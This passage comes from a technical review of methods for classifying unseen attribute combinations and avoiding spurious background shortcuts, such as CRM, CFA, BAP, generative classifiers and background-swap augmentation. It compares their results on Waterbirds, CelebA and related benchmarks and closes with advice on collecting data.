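CRM scores lower than some other methods on other measures. In the paper's table, its balanced accuracy is 90.1%, against 91.7% for both LC and sLA, although the paper describes CRM as the best method on this measure too. Its average accuracy is also lower (91.0%, against 93.1% for LC). CRM may therefore do better on one or two tiny groups and slightly worse on most of the rest. Checking this would require the accuracy and number of test images for each of the 32 groups.

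### The effect of the bias and the test frequencies

Mahajan and colleagues repeated the experiments with the learned bias in place of the extrapolated one, and with the group frequencies of the actual test set in place of equal frequencies. Mean worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | Extrapolated bias, equal frequencies | Learned bias, equal frequencies | Extrapolated bias, test-set frequencies | Learned bias, test-set frequencies |
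|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78.7% | 55.7% | 75.2% | 51.3% |
| CelebA | 81.8% | 58.9% | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.4% | 58.7% | 65.1% | 56.1% |
| MultiNLI | 58.7% | 30.4% | 41.4% | 22.2% |
| CivilComments | 67.9% | 52.4% | 48.1% | 62.3% |
| NICO++ | 40.3% | 31.0% | 41.0% | 27.7% |

With equal frequencies, the extrapolated bias does better than the learned bias on every dataset, by 9 to 28 points. The two biases should agree on the seen groups, so most of the difference presumably comes from the missing group, which had no training examples from which to learn a bias. On Waterbirds, CRM with the learned bias would rank well below sLA. The additive energies alone therefore don't explain CRM's results.

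With the test-set frequencies, the extrapolated bias has a less consistent advantage. It performs about as well as the learned bias on CelebA but 14 points worse on CivilComments. If the theory described CivilComments well, the extrapolated bias should not perform that much worse, so the additive assumption or the bias estimate may be inaccurate there.

The choice of frequencies matters about as much as the bias. Using the test-set frequencies raises average accuracy on CelebA from 91.1% to 94.3%, but lowers worst-group accuracy by almost 48 points. Blond men make up only 0.9% of the test set, so the classifier needs much stronger evidence to label a man as blond. Both changes are smaller on Waterbirds, where average accuracy rises by 4.5 points and worst-group accuracy falls by 3.5.

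The theorem requires the true test frequencies, but equal frequencies give better worst-group accuracy on five of the six datasets. The true frequencies are meant to minimise total mistakes, while equal frequencies protect rare groups, so a user who knows how common the groups will be in practice still has to decide which aim matters more.

A user who treats all combinations as equally common should first remove the impossible ones from the list. Otherwise, in a large grid such as C-GQA's, impossible pairs would get a large share of the total probability.

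### Labels and other practical limits

CRM needs a label for every attribute of every training example, because the network learns to predict the combination of attributes. Waterbirds comes with these labels, but in an ordinary photo collection someone has to decide which attributes matter and label them. An attribute that nobody thought to label gets no energy term, and the network may still use it as a shortcut.

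Mahajan and colleagues call this need for labels a key limitation. They suggest inferring the missing attributes first, as Tsirigotis and colleagues do for logit adjustment, but leave combining the two methods to future work. The combination could fail when a group is missing from the training data. If waterbirds on land are missing and the inference step mislabels a few waterbirds on water as belonging to that group, CRM would learn the group's bias from the mislabelled images instead of extrapolating it.

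The published results also come only from the team that designed the method, and they cover just one image network and one text network, both several years old. In five of the six datasets, only one combination was missing at a time. The sixth, NICO++, has 23 missing combinations, but the methods' scores on it differ little. It is therefore still unclear how well CRM works on real data with many combinations missing at once.

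## Keeping attributes separate in the network's representation

CRM builds its assumption about missing combinations into the network's scores. Another approach gives each attribute its own directions in the network's features, the numbers that the last layer receives. A linear classifier for the bird can then ignore the background, even in pairings that never occurred in training.

Ideally, the features of an image are a sum of one part per attribute:

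$$\phi(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_{i,z_i}$$

Here $u_{i,z_i}$ is a fixed vector for the value $z_i$ of attribute $i$. Changes in different attributes should also be at right angles:

$$(u_{i,a} - u_{i,b}) \perp (u_{j,a'} - u_{j,b'}) \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

In Waterbirds, this means that the step from "landbird" to "waterbird" is at a right angle to the step from "water" to "land".

To see why the angle matters, take the earlier example with two features, where each group is a single point, and tilt the step from water to land:

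| Group | Right angle | Tilted |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Waterbirds on water | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Landbirds on land | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Waterbirds on land (missing) | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0.6) |

In both columns, the features are the sum of a bird part and a background part. Ordinary training of a linear layer tends towards the line with the widest margin, which in both cases is the line where the first feature equals 0.5. Waterbirds on land fall on the correct side of this line when the two parts are at a right angle, but on the wrong side when the features are tilted, because changing the background to land also shifts the features 0.8 units towards "landbird". Another line would classify all four groups correctly, but its margin on the three groups seen in training is narrower (0.3 instead of 0.5).

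A slight tilt does no harm, because the classifier's answer changes only if moving a waterbird to land shifts its representation toward landbirds by more than half the distance between the two kinds of bird. If the tilt goes the other way, waterbirds on land are classified correctly, but landbirds on land can be misclassified when they are the group missing from training.

### When the structure is necessary

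Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what features must look like if a linear classifier is to handle unseen combinations. They set three requirements:

- *Divisibility*: the classifier has a region of feature space for every combination of values. This takes at least as many features as there are attributes, which is hardly a restriction for real networks.
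- *Transferability*: after training on any permitted set of combinations, the classifier names every attribute correctly on all combinations.
- *Stability*: training on a different permitted set gives the same probabilities for each attribute on every input.

They prove that these requirements force the features to be sums of orthogonal parts when each attribute has two values and the classifier is trained by gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss. The proof covers two choices of permitted sets: all sets of $2^{m-1}+1$ combinations, just over half the grid, and all sets made of a base combination and the $m$ combinations that differ from it in one attribute. With two attributes, both choices amount to any three of the four groups, so the theorem applies to the four versions of Waterbirds that each drop one group.

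The argument starts from the widest-margin line. If the probabilities stay the same whichever group is dropped, every training point must lie on the edge of the margin. Changing the background then doesn't change the bird score, and the weights for the bird point along the step from landbird to waterbird. The background step must therefore be at a right angle to the bird step. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for the same binary setting, that features with this structure satisfy all three requirements.

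The word "requires" in the title is justified only under the stability condition. Suppose landbirds on land in the example were at (0.3, 0.95) and waterbirds on land at (1.3, 0.95), which makes the angle about 72 degrees. A widest-margin classifier would still label all four groups correctly whichever one was missing from training, though its confidence would differ each time. A representation can therefore give correct labels without meeting all of the theorem's requirements.

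The theorem also assumes that each combination is a single input, whereas real data can contain many different images of the same combination. And it assumes that the features stay fixed while the classifier is retrained on different sets. In practice, someone whose data lacks some combinations has one training set, and may use it to train the features too.

### How close pretrained models come

Uselis and colleagues measured the structure in three families of pretrained image networks. CLIP and SigLIP are vision-language models, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO learns from images alone. For each attribute value, they averaged the features of all images with that value to estimate the value's part. They then measured the share of the variation in the features that sums of these parts explain. Before measuring this, they kept only the directions that linear probes for the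 attributes use, and rescaled them so that a few large directions would not dominate.

The sums explained 40% to 60% of the variation (an R² of 0.4 to 0.6), compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Every model beat the baseline on each dataset, but the two ranges overlap, so on some images much of the apparent structure may not require training. The evidence for right angles is clearer. The cosine similarity of two directions is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. Between the directions of different attributes, it averaged 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. In the two-feature example, a cosine of 0.1 would cause a mistake only if the background step were more than five times as long as the bird step.

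To test whether the structure goes with better performance, they trained linear probes on 10% of all combinations and tested them on a different 10%. On all three datasets, models with a higher R² were more accurate on the unseen combinations, and the pattern held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%. This correlation across models doesn't establish that making features more linear would raise accuracy, because a network that is better in general may have both more linear features and more accurate probes.

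Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, pasted random objects onto random scenes to make 300,000 composites, and compared the features of each composite with the sum of the features of the object alone and the scene alone. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2, all in networks of the same design. These figures probably overstate how additive the features are. As Zaazou and Thomas note, features of natural images from such models all lie within a narrow cone, so even unrelated images can have a high cosine similarity. Uselis and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the average features first, and they find DINO about as linear as the other families.

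If one group in a two-by-two grid is unseen, a tester can't check linearity, because a sum always fits the other three groups exactly, as with additive energies. But the tester can calculate the angle between the step from landbird to waterbird on water and the step from water to land for landbirds, because both steps use only seen groups.

### Compositional Feature Alignment

An early method for producing this structure on purpose comes from Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment*. Compositional Feature Alignment (CFA) adds two linear heads to a pretrained network. One predicts the class and the other predicts the domain, such as a photograph or a sketch. For an image of class $y$ in domain $e$, the loss is

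$$\frac{1}{K}\,\ell\big(\beta_1 W_1\phi(x),\, y\big) + \frac{\lambda}{E}\,\ell\big(\beta_2 W_2\phi(x),\, e\big), \qquad \text{with } W_1 W_2^\top = 0$$

where $K$ and $E$ are the numbers of classes and domains, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are scaling factors, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the domain term. The condition on the right keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles. Training has two stages:

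1. Freeze the network and train the two heads.
2. Freeze the heads and train the network, so that its features line up with them.

Wang and colleagues prove that the best features for the second stage are the sum of a class part and a domain part at right angles to each other. The proof assumes that the features of each training image can take any value, and it covers only training images. They point out that images of an unseen combination are not guaranteed to follow the same pattern.

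Their experiments also depart from the theory. They set $\lambda$ to zero in the second stage to save computation, so the domain head affects the network only through its earlier influence on the class head. They also replaced the strict right-angle condition with a penalty.

To test the method, they built CG-Bench, a benchmark suite made from four existing datasets. Office-Home and DomainNet show objects in different styles, iWildCam has camera-trap pictures of animals, and FMoW has satellite images. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on the unseen combinations (for FMoW, on the worst region). The last two columns are for networks whose parameters are averaged from before and after training, a simple technique that often preserves more of what the original network could do.

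| Dataset | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | CFA | Ordinary, averaged | CFA, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 50.3% | 51.0% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 56.9% |
| DomainNet | 6.6% | 7.5% | 7.3% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| iWildCam | 6.9% | 16.5% | 18.3% | 13.7% | 19.7% |
| FMoW | 18.8% | 38.7% | 41.6% | 40.6% | 36.6% |

Without averaging, CFA gained about 2 to 3 points on three datasets and nothing on DomainNet. With DINOv2 in place of CLIP, it reached 39.2% on Office-Home, slightly less than a linear probe on the original features (40.0%).

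The DomainNet scores are far below the 82% that fine-tuned CLIP achieves on seen combinations, mostly because the held-out images, such as drawings that are difficult to recognise in any case, were harder to begin with. Wang and colleagues held out the fifth of the combinations on which CLIP was least accurate before any fine-tuning. At that stage, CLIP scored 61.7% on the combinations they kept and 6.6% on those they removed. The gap is therefore weak evidence of the effect of leaving combinations out.

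CFA needs few domain labels. On Office-Home, it reached 53.4% with domain labels for 10% of the training images. When CLIP predicted all the domain labels, CFA reached 52.0%, a point above ordinary fine-tuning.

### Attribute Invariant Networks

Camposampiero and colleagues, who devised the compositional similarity index, separate the attributes through the network's design instead of the loss. Their Attribute Invariant Networks (AINs) predict each attribute $i$ with

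$$f_i(x) = g_i\big(s(h_i(x))\big)$$

where the parts work as follows:

1. The first layer $h_i$ belongs to attribute $i$ alone and extracts features for it.
2. A shared body $s$, which contains most of the network's parameters, processes the features of each attribute separately.
3. A small head $g_i$ turns the result into a prediction for attribute $i$.

A mistake about colour never changes the first layer for shape during training, because that layer isn't used to predict colour. In an ordinary network, errors on every attribute change the same layers. Using a whole network for each attribute would separate them most thoroughly, but it would add 300% to 600% to the number of parameters in a standard ResNet-18, whereas AINs add only 6.4% to 16%.

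Accuracy on unseen combinations rose by 23.4 points on average over six datasets. Results for four of them were as follows:

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | AIN | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

An answer counts as correct only if every attribute is right, which makes these scores look low. A network that got each of six attributes right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score 53%.

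AINs save parameters but not necessarily time, since the shared body has to run once for each attribute. The design also doesn't guarantee separate features, because the body still learns from all the attributes, and the first layer for shape can still learn to detect colour if colour helps to predict shape.

That makes it doubtful whether AINs would help on Waterbirds. Training a separate network for the bird on bird labels alone is ordinary training, and the resulting network relies on the background because the background helps to predict the bird. Keeping the background's errors out of the bird's first layer doesn't change this. The experiments used the same mostly computer-drawn datasets as the team's comparison of splits, so the results don't show how well AINs work on photographs with a strong shortcut.

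### Anchoring an object's features

Zaazou and Thomas attack the shortcut more directly, by training a network to give an object the same features on any background. Their method, Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP), uses the approximate sum of object and background parts in two phases:

1. Cut an object out of its photograph, paste it onto $K$ random backgrounds and average the features that a frozen vision-language model gives the results. This average is the object's anchor.
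2. Train a copy of the model so that the same object on new backgrounds has features close to its anchor.

If the features are roughly sums, the anchor is

$$a \approx u_{\text{object}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_{\text{background}}^{(k)}$$

The second term approaches the same average background for every object, so it carries no information about the class. The remaining variance from individual backgrounds shrinks in proportion to $1/K$.

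On Waterbirds-100%, where both small groups are missing, worst-group accuracy with a linear probe was as follows:

| Features | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| Trained to classify the same composites | 71.4% | 76.8% |
| BAP | 91.8% | 92.7% |

This doesn't contradict the proof that a diagonal recovers nothing, because only the linear probe was trained without waterbirds on land. The network has already processed such images, since the composites combine birds and scenes from the same collections as Waterbirds, with backgrounds chosen at random. The middle row shows how much the composites help without the anchors, which add another 16 to 20 points.

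The anchors have to be meaningful for the network to work well on real photographs. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with two arbitrary vectors, one per class, the network still reached 90.2% on composites like those it had trained on, but only 11.7% on real photographs.

With proper anchors, the benefit also appeared on natural images. In one test on NICO++, all training cars were on grass and all training trucks were on water. BAP raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy by 30 points, although the composites contained no trucks.

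The method requires the object's approximate location. Fifty cut-out objects were enough to come within 3 points of the full result, and bounding boxes instead of exact outlines still gave 82.5% with CLIP. The method can't help with CelebA, because hair colour can't be cut out of one image and pasted onto a person of another gender. It also makes the network worse at recognising backgrounds, which matters if other tasks use the same features.

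### Generative classifiers

A generative classifier learns what the inputs of each class look like, and then uses Bayes' rule to choose the class:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big[\log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y)\big]$$

It has to model the whole image, so it can't stop at the background even if the background nearly determines the class. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* tests this idea with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify an image, the procedure is:

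1. Add random noise to the image.
2. Ask the model to predict the noise, once for each class, with that class given as a label.
3. Repeat with other random noise and average the errors.
4. Choose the class with the lowest average error.

For text, a language model computes the probability of the passage when it follows each class's marker, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction.

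When all networks were trained from scratch, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training. The gains were smaller on CelebA (69.4% against 50.5%) and CivilComments (61.4% against 53.3%). On CivilComments, accuracy on ordinary test data fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

The researchers traced part of the generative classifiers' advantage to the training signal. An ordinary classifier soon uses the shortcut to get the large groups right, and then learns almost nothing more from those examples. A generative classifier can always improve its model of an example, so it keeps learning from the large groups. Merely adding a generative task to an ordinary text classifier did not help. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4% with the extra task and 35.7% without it.

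None of these is a dropped-group test, where a combination is missing from training but appears at test time. Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments kept their small groups in training, and the test images in the other two datasets come from a new hospital or a later period.

Generative classifiers may help less when a group is missing from the training data. A generative classifier that modelled its training data perfectly would give the same class probabilities as a perfect ordinary classifier. In the example with four Gaussian clouds, it would get only about 46% of the missing group right. Any advantage must therefore come from how the two kinds of classifier learn from limited data.

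That advantage also depends on the data. In a simple artificial task, the generative method did better than the ordinary one on the worst group when the feature that defines the class varied little within each class (a standard deviation of 0.15), but worse when that feature varied more (0.6). Diffusion classifiers are also slow because each image requires many passes through the network for every class. According to the paper, they need too much computation at test time to be practical.

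### Combinations seen in pretraining

A combination that is missing from the fine-tuning data may still have appeared in a network's pretraining data. Photographs of ducks on grass, for example, are common on the web. If a model is fine-tuned on Waterbirds without any images of waterbirds on land and still classifies such images correctly, it may have generalized from the other combinations, or its pretraining data may have included waterbirds on land.

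In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two. They searched the pretraining data of several CLIP models and kept test images whose objects each appeared in that data, but never in that combination. The models then had to find the right image for a caption, or the right caption for an image.

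When searching for images, the models did about as well on the new combinations as on familiar ones. When searching for captions, they did slightly worse. Success depended on how often each object had appeared in pretraining. The researchers combined these counts with a geometric mean:

$$f_{\text{avg}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} f(o_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

Two objects with 1,000,000 and 100 appearances have a geometric mean of 10,000, so one rare object greatly lowers the mean. The chance of success rose roughly in line with the logarithm of this mean, which suggests that rare objects limit performance more than rare combinations do.

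The evidence has two weaknesses. First, Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object as present only if it was in the caption and an image-tagging program found it. Background objects often go unmentioned in captions, so some combinations they counted as new were probably visible in the pretraining images. Second, they tested combinations of objects rather than objects against backgrounds. They expect the result to extend to backgrounds, but ignoring a lake when naming a bird is a different task from finding a caption for a picture of a dog and a kite.

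If the answers are right, users have little reason to care whether the network inferred a combination or saw it in pretraining, but researchers testing whether a training method can infer missing combinations need to know. They need to either search the pretraining data or train networks from scratch. At the least, they should start all the methods they compare from the same pretrained network.

### Vision-language models on Waterbirds-style images

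A vision-language model can also classify images without training on the dataset, which is called zero-shot classification. The model then doesn't learn the dataset's shortcut, but it may have learned others during pretraining.

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tested three such models on Waterbirds:

| Model | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
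|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 70.6% | 86.5% |
| SAM3 | 38.0% | 64.1% |
| CLIP (ViT-bigG-14) | 31.5% | 60.0% |

Roder and Schweighofer prompted Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a multimodal language model that reasons before it answers, to ignore the background. They report that its accuracy dropped significantly without this instruction. CLIP's prediction was the class name that best matched the image. For SAM3, which outlines objects that the user names, they chose the class whose outline covered the largest area.

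For comparison, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training reached 74.9% on the worst group when its training data included the small groups, and 33.4% when it didn't. Qwen3-VL is therefore much better than ordinary training when both small groups are missing, but slightly worse when they are only rare. Qwen3-VL dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

Some of the zero-shot errors have causes other than the background. "Landbird" is an unusual word, and a model may not classify species as waterbirds the way the dataset does. Results on Spawrious, where the classes are familiar dog breeds, support this explanation. CLIP had a higher worst-group accuracy than every trained method in three of the dataset's six versions. In the hard many-to-many version, for example, it reached 79.9%, compared with 66.7% for the best trained method. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that this is because dogs are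 common in pretraining data and the breeds have no strong link with particular backgrounds.

Larger models are not reliably better at keeping attributes separate. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters on UrbanCars. The images in this dataset show city and country cars pasted onto city or country scenes next to a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The scene and the second object are the spurious attributes, and combining them with the car type gives eight groups.

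The number of parameters had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, but only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. In comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger one did better in 12 cases and worse in 13. Three models whose ImageNet accuracies were within about 2 points of each other had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%, so a user can't rely on ImageNet accuracy to choose a model with high worst-group accuracy.

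The amount of pretraining data correlated more strongly, at 0.41. Filtering the data also seemed to help: models trained on one filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the filtered collection also included extra training signals, and the two groups of models may have differed in design.

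Shortcuts from pretraining also affect models that answer questions about images. *SpurLens* (2025) found that these models are worse at recognising objects when the things that usually appear with them are absent. The part that processes the image had the same weakness on its own, so better reasoning in the language part may not fully correct it.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models on 124 kinds of spurious correlation in realistic images. The best commercial model answered 37.1% of the questions correctly, a low score partly because the questions come from mistakes that an earlier model, GPT-4o, had made. Fine-tuning on varied synthetic examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, including on kinds of correlation not in the fine-tuning data.

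Training a linear probe on skewed data can make it less accurate than a zero-shot classifier on unseen combinations. In Zaazou and Thomas's experiments, zero-shot CLIP reached 51.3% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, but a linear probe trained on its features with both small groups missing reached only 24.5%. For SigLIP 2, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 21.9%. The features had not changed, so the training labels must have led the probe to use the background more than the zero-shot classifier did. When the training data included the small groups, the probes beat the zero-shot classifiers, reaching 61.6% for CLIP and 67.4% for SigLIP 2.

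Anyone who adapts a pretrained model to data that lacks some attribute combinations should therefore keep the zero-shot version for comparison. Validation data that lacks the same combinations will favour the trained version, so the background swap is a fairer comparison if one also measures each version's accuracy.

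## Collecting or generating the missing combinations

One can add some of the missing combinations to the training data instead of training the classifier to cope without them. The collector then has to decide whether to spend the budget on new combinations or on more images of the old ones, and which new combinations to choose.

### More images or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, compared these options on grids with two attributes of $n$ values each. Every value appears in training with exactly $k$ values of the other attribute. The network has to predict the values of both attributes, and it is tested on the $n(n-k)$ combinations left out of training.

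More images made little difference. With $n = 3$ and $k = 1$, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on up to four times as many images was still 60 to 80 points less accurate on unseen combinations than on seen ones.

On coloured MNIST, accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 66.0% to 95.1% when each digit appeared in 8 of the 10 colours during training instead of 4. Both training sets had 60,000 images, so the set with more combinations had half as many images of each (750 instead of 1,500).

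More values per attribute also helped, with the dataset size held fixed. In the main version of this experiment, $k$ was always $n - 1$, so the share of combinations seen rose with the number of values. But accuracy also tended to rise with $n$ when $k$ was fixed, even though that share then fell.

The experiment on the number of images is weaker evidence than it looks. With $k = 1$, the seen combinations form a diagonal, so the training labels can't determine the unseen ones, however many images there are. Two other results are more informative because their grids are connected. On MPI3D, with $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, more images again didn't help. A vision transformer that had seen each of 14 shapes in 13 of 14 colours scored 66.0% with 60,000 images and 57.3% with 120,000.

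The networks' features may explain why covering more combinations helps. When the training data covered less than about 10% of the grid, even a linear probe trained on all combinations could not reliably predict the attributes from the features. Between 25% and 75%, the probe could, but the network's accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60% to 80%. Above 75%, the features were close to a sum of separate components, one for each attribute ($R^2$ above 0.8), and accuracy exceeded 90% on most datasets.

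Uselis and colleagues also prove that if the features are exactly such sums, and the parts are linearly independent, two partners per value are enough to classify every unseen combination. Their proof arranges the seen combinations in a single closed loop, so it does not cover the many-to-many type of Spawrious, which also has two partners per value but whose graph is not connected.

The experiments cover only two attributes at a time, mostly in computer-drawn images, and every value of one attribute is paired with the same number of values of the other. The researchers also used test-set accuracy to choose the best point in training, so the scores are optimistic. Their averages over both attributes can hide large differences. With $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, accuracy on MNIST digits fell by about 78 points on unseen combinations, while each dataset had at least one attribute whose accuracy fell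 by no more than 17 points.

Pretraining reduces the need for coverage but doesn't remove it. A small nonlinear classifier using frozen features from a large DINO model reached 70% on unseen combinations of shape and colour after training on a quarter of all combinations, and 91% after training on three quarters.

### A collection plan

Suppose someone wants to recognise five kinds of bird on four backgrounds and has photographs of six of the 20 combinations. The numbers in the table show the order in which to collect six more:

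| | Lake | Beach | Forest | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duck** | seen | seen | 1 | 2 |
| **Gull** | 4 | seen | | |
| **Owl** | | | seen | 3 |
| **Woodpecker** | | 5 | seen | |
| **Pheasant** | | | 6 | seen |

Before any new data is collected, the graph of values has three separate pieces. One contains ducks, gulls, lakes and beaches, another contains owls, woodpeckers and forests, and the last contains pheasants and fields. The seen combinations determine only one of the 14 missing ones, gulls on lakes.

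Each new combination can join at most two pieces, so connecting three pieces takes two. Many pairs would work, but some give much shorter paths. Adding ducks in forests and ducks in fields gives ducks every background, so a path of three lines connects the bird and background in each of the 12 combinations still missing. For example, the sum for an owl on a lake is (owl, forest) − (duck, forest) + (duck, lake). Adding gulls in forests and woodpeckers in fields would also connect the graph, but the path from "pheasant" to "lake" would then have seven lines, and the inference would add up the errors of seven groups.

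Ducks in forests should get the most images, because 8 of the 12 inferences use them. The plan also has no redundancy at this stage, so if those photographs turn out to be unusable, the graph becomes disconnected again.

The third addition should therefore close a loop that includes this combination. Adding owls in fields completes the loop from owls to forests, ducks, fields and back to owls. We can then hide the real photographs of ducks in forests, predict that group from the other three, and check the additive assumption against the hidden images.

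A loop also makes the inferences more precise. If the errors on the seen groups are independent and equally large, an inference from three groups has three times the error variance of one group. If the two routes around the loop are weighted optimally, adding owls in fields lowers the average variance over the remaining missing combinations from 3 to 2.5 times that of one group. Adding gulls on lakes instead would lower it only to about 2.7, because that loop does not include ducks in forests.

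After the last three additions, every bird appears with at least two backgrounds, and every background with at least two birds. The training data then contains 12 of the 20 combinations, and each of the 12 can serve as a check because the other 11 determine it.

A connected graph is only the minimum. The graph for coloured MNIST with four colours per digit was also connected, but the network scored only 66.0% on the unseen combinations. A fixed budget is better spread over many combinations than concentrated on a few. The plan also treats all missing combinations as equally important. If one of them will be common in use, or if its attributes probably change each other's appearance, it is better to photograph that combination than to rely on the classifier to generalise to it.

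### Generating images of a missing combination

When nobody can photograph a combination, one can make images of it from the ones that exist. For a background attribute, most methods follow the same steps:

1. Find the object and mark the pixels that belong to it.
2. Cut it out.
3. Place it on the background of another image, after filling the hole left by that image's own object, or have an image generator paint a new background around it.
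4. Give the new image the class of the object and the label of the new background.
5. Discard images in which the object has become unrecognisable.

Automated Background Swapping (AutoBackSwap), by Roder and Schweighofer, reuses the backgrounds in the training set. For Waterbirds, one person marked the bird in 287 training images on a coarse grid of 16 by 16 patches, which took a little over four hours. A small network trained on these marks then found the bird in the other images. During training, the program pastes each bird, randomly resized, rotated and shifted, onto a background drawn equally often from the images of each class. The method needs no background labels because class and background mostly coincide in the training set.

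*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* generates images with ready-made models. Grounding DINO finds the named object, SAM traces its outline, and FLUX.1-Fill paints four new backgrounds from text prompts (two of water and two of land for Waterbirds). The program pastes the original bird back with a slightly shrunken, blurred mask and keeps the image only if Grounding DINO still finds a bird. Before the classifier learns the classes, its network learns to give similar features to the same bird on different backgrounds. The last training stage uses group DRO.

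*SAGE* groups similar training images within each class into clusters and gives each cluster an invented word. It then fine-tunes the image generator Stable Diffusion on prompts that contain the class name and the cluster's word. The generator produces extra training images, mostly for small clusters, and a balanced set for retraining the classifier's last layer.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was as follows:

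| Method | Extra information needed | Small groups in training | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBackSwap | Rough bird masks for 287 images | Rare | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| AutoBackSwap | Rough bird masks for 287 images | Both missing | 33.4% | 92.2% |
| Generative randomisation | Group labels and three pretrained models | Rare | 70.8% | 92.5% |
| SAGE | A pretrained generator, but no group labels | Rare | 73.2% | 89.5% |

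Only AutoBackSwap has a result with groups missing entirely, and its score fell by less than one point without them. In the same test, group DRO fell to 27.6% and last-layer retraining to 15.1%, both below ordinary training. An older method that also edits backgrounds, but uses exact outlines of every training bird, reached 79.1%.

AutoBackSwap can succeed without the small groups because its masks mark which part of the image determines the class. However, the test wasn't strict, because Roder and Schweighofer tuned every method on the version of Waterbirds that includes the small groups and kept the same settings after removing those groups.

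The gains on their other datasets varied. In the hard many-to-many version of Spawrious, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 64.3%. In the easy one-to-one version, it didn't rise (89.1% against 88.9%). On Spurious Vehicles, a new set of generated images in which four vehicle types swap surroundings between training and test, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%.

Generative randomisation could in principle supply images for a group that has no training examples. The roughly 1,000 images of waterbirds on water would yield about 2,000 of waterbirds on land, even if the training set had none. But the paper's Waterbirds test kept the small groups, and its other tests used new backgrounds rather than new combinations, so none of them tested an empty group. When groups are rare but not empty, a simpler method may do as well. In the paper's comparison, last-layer retraining on balanced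 validation data scored 92.3%, against 92.5% for the full generative procedure. Without the stage that matches features across backgrounds, the generative procedure scored 89.6%.

SAGE would have more trouble with an empty group, because it learns its invented words from clusters of real images. If there are no waterbirds on land, no cluster represents them. One could combine the class name "waterbird" with the word for a cluster of landbirds in a forest, but SAGE doesn't do this. However, it also works for attributes that can't be cut out. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 44.6% to 85.7%.

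Most of SAGE's gain comes from retraining the last layer. On Waterbirds, adding the targeted images alone raised worst-group accuracy by 4.3 points, to 77.5%, while retraining the last layer of an ordinary classifier on the synthetic balanced set raised it to as much as 88.6%. The choice of images also matters, since adding the same number of images from the original generator, with prompts that named only the class, lowered accuracy to 70.5%.

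### Traces of editing as a new shortcut

Suppose every waterbird on land in the training set is synthetic and every other image is real. A classifier can then tell waterbirds from landbirds on land by the blurred edges or odd lighting of the synthetic images, and if it relies on these cues, it will fail on real waterbirds on land.

*Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) found that when edited images were used to even out the groups, an image captioning model learned to associate traces of editing with women and tended to write "woman" for edited test images. The problem nearly disappeared when all the training images were synthetic and the traces were spread equally over the groups. AutoBackSwap has a similar safeguard, since it pastes the birds of both classes onto both kinds of background.

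*From Fake to Real* (2023) trains a model on balanced synthetic images first and then, in a separate stage, on real ones. If the real images are missing a group, though, the second stage could reintroduce the shortcut.

To check whether the classifier uses traces of the editing, one can run real images from seen groups through the same editing steps without changing the type of background. If its predictions shift towards one class, the classifier is using them.

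Testing on Waterbirds can miss this weakness, because the test images are pasted composites, like AutoBackSwap's training images. A classifier trained on pasted birds may therefore do better on Waterbirds than on natural photographs. The gains on Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles are useful evidence because a generator produced each of those test images as a whole.

### Generators with gaps of their own

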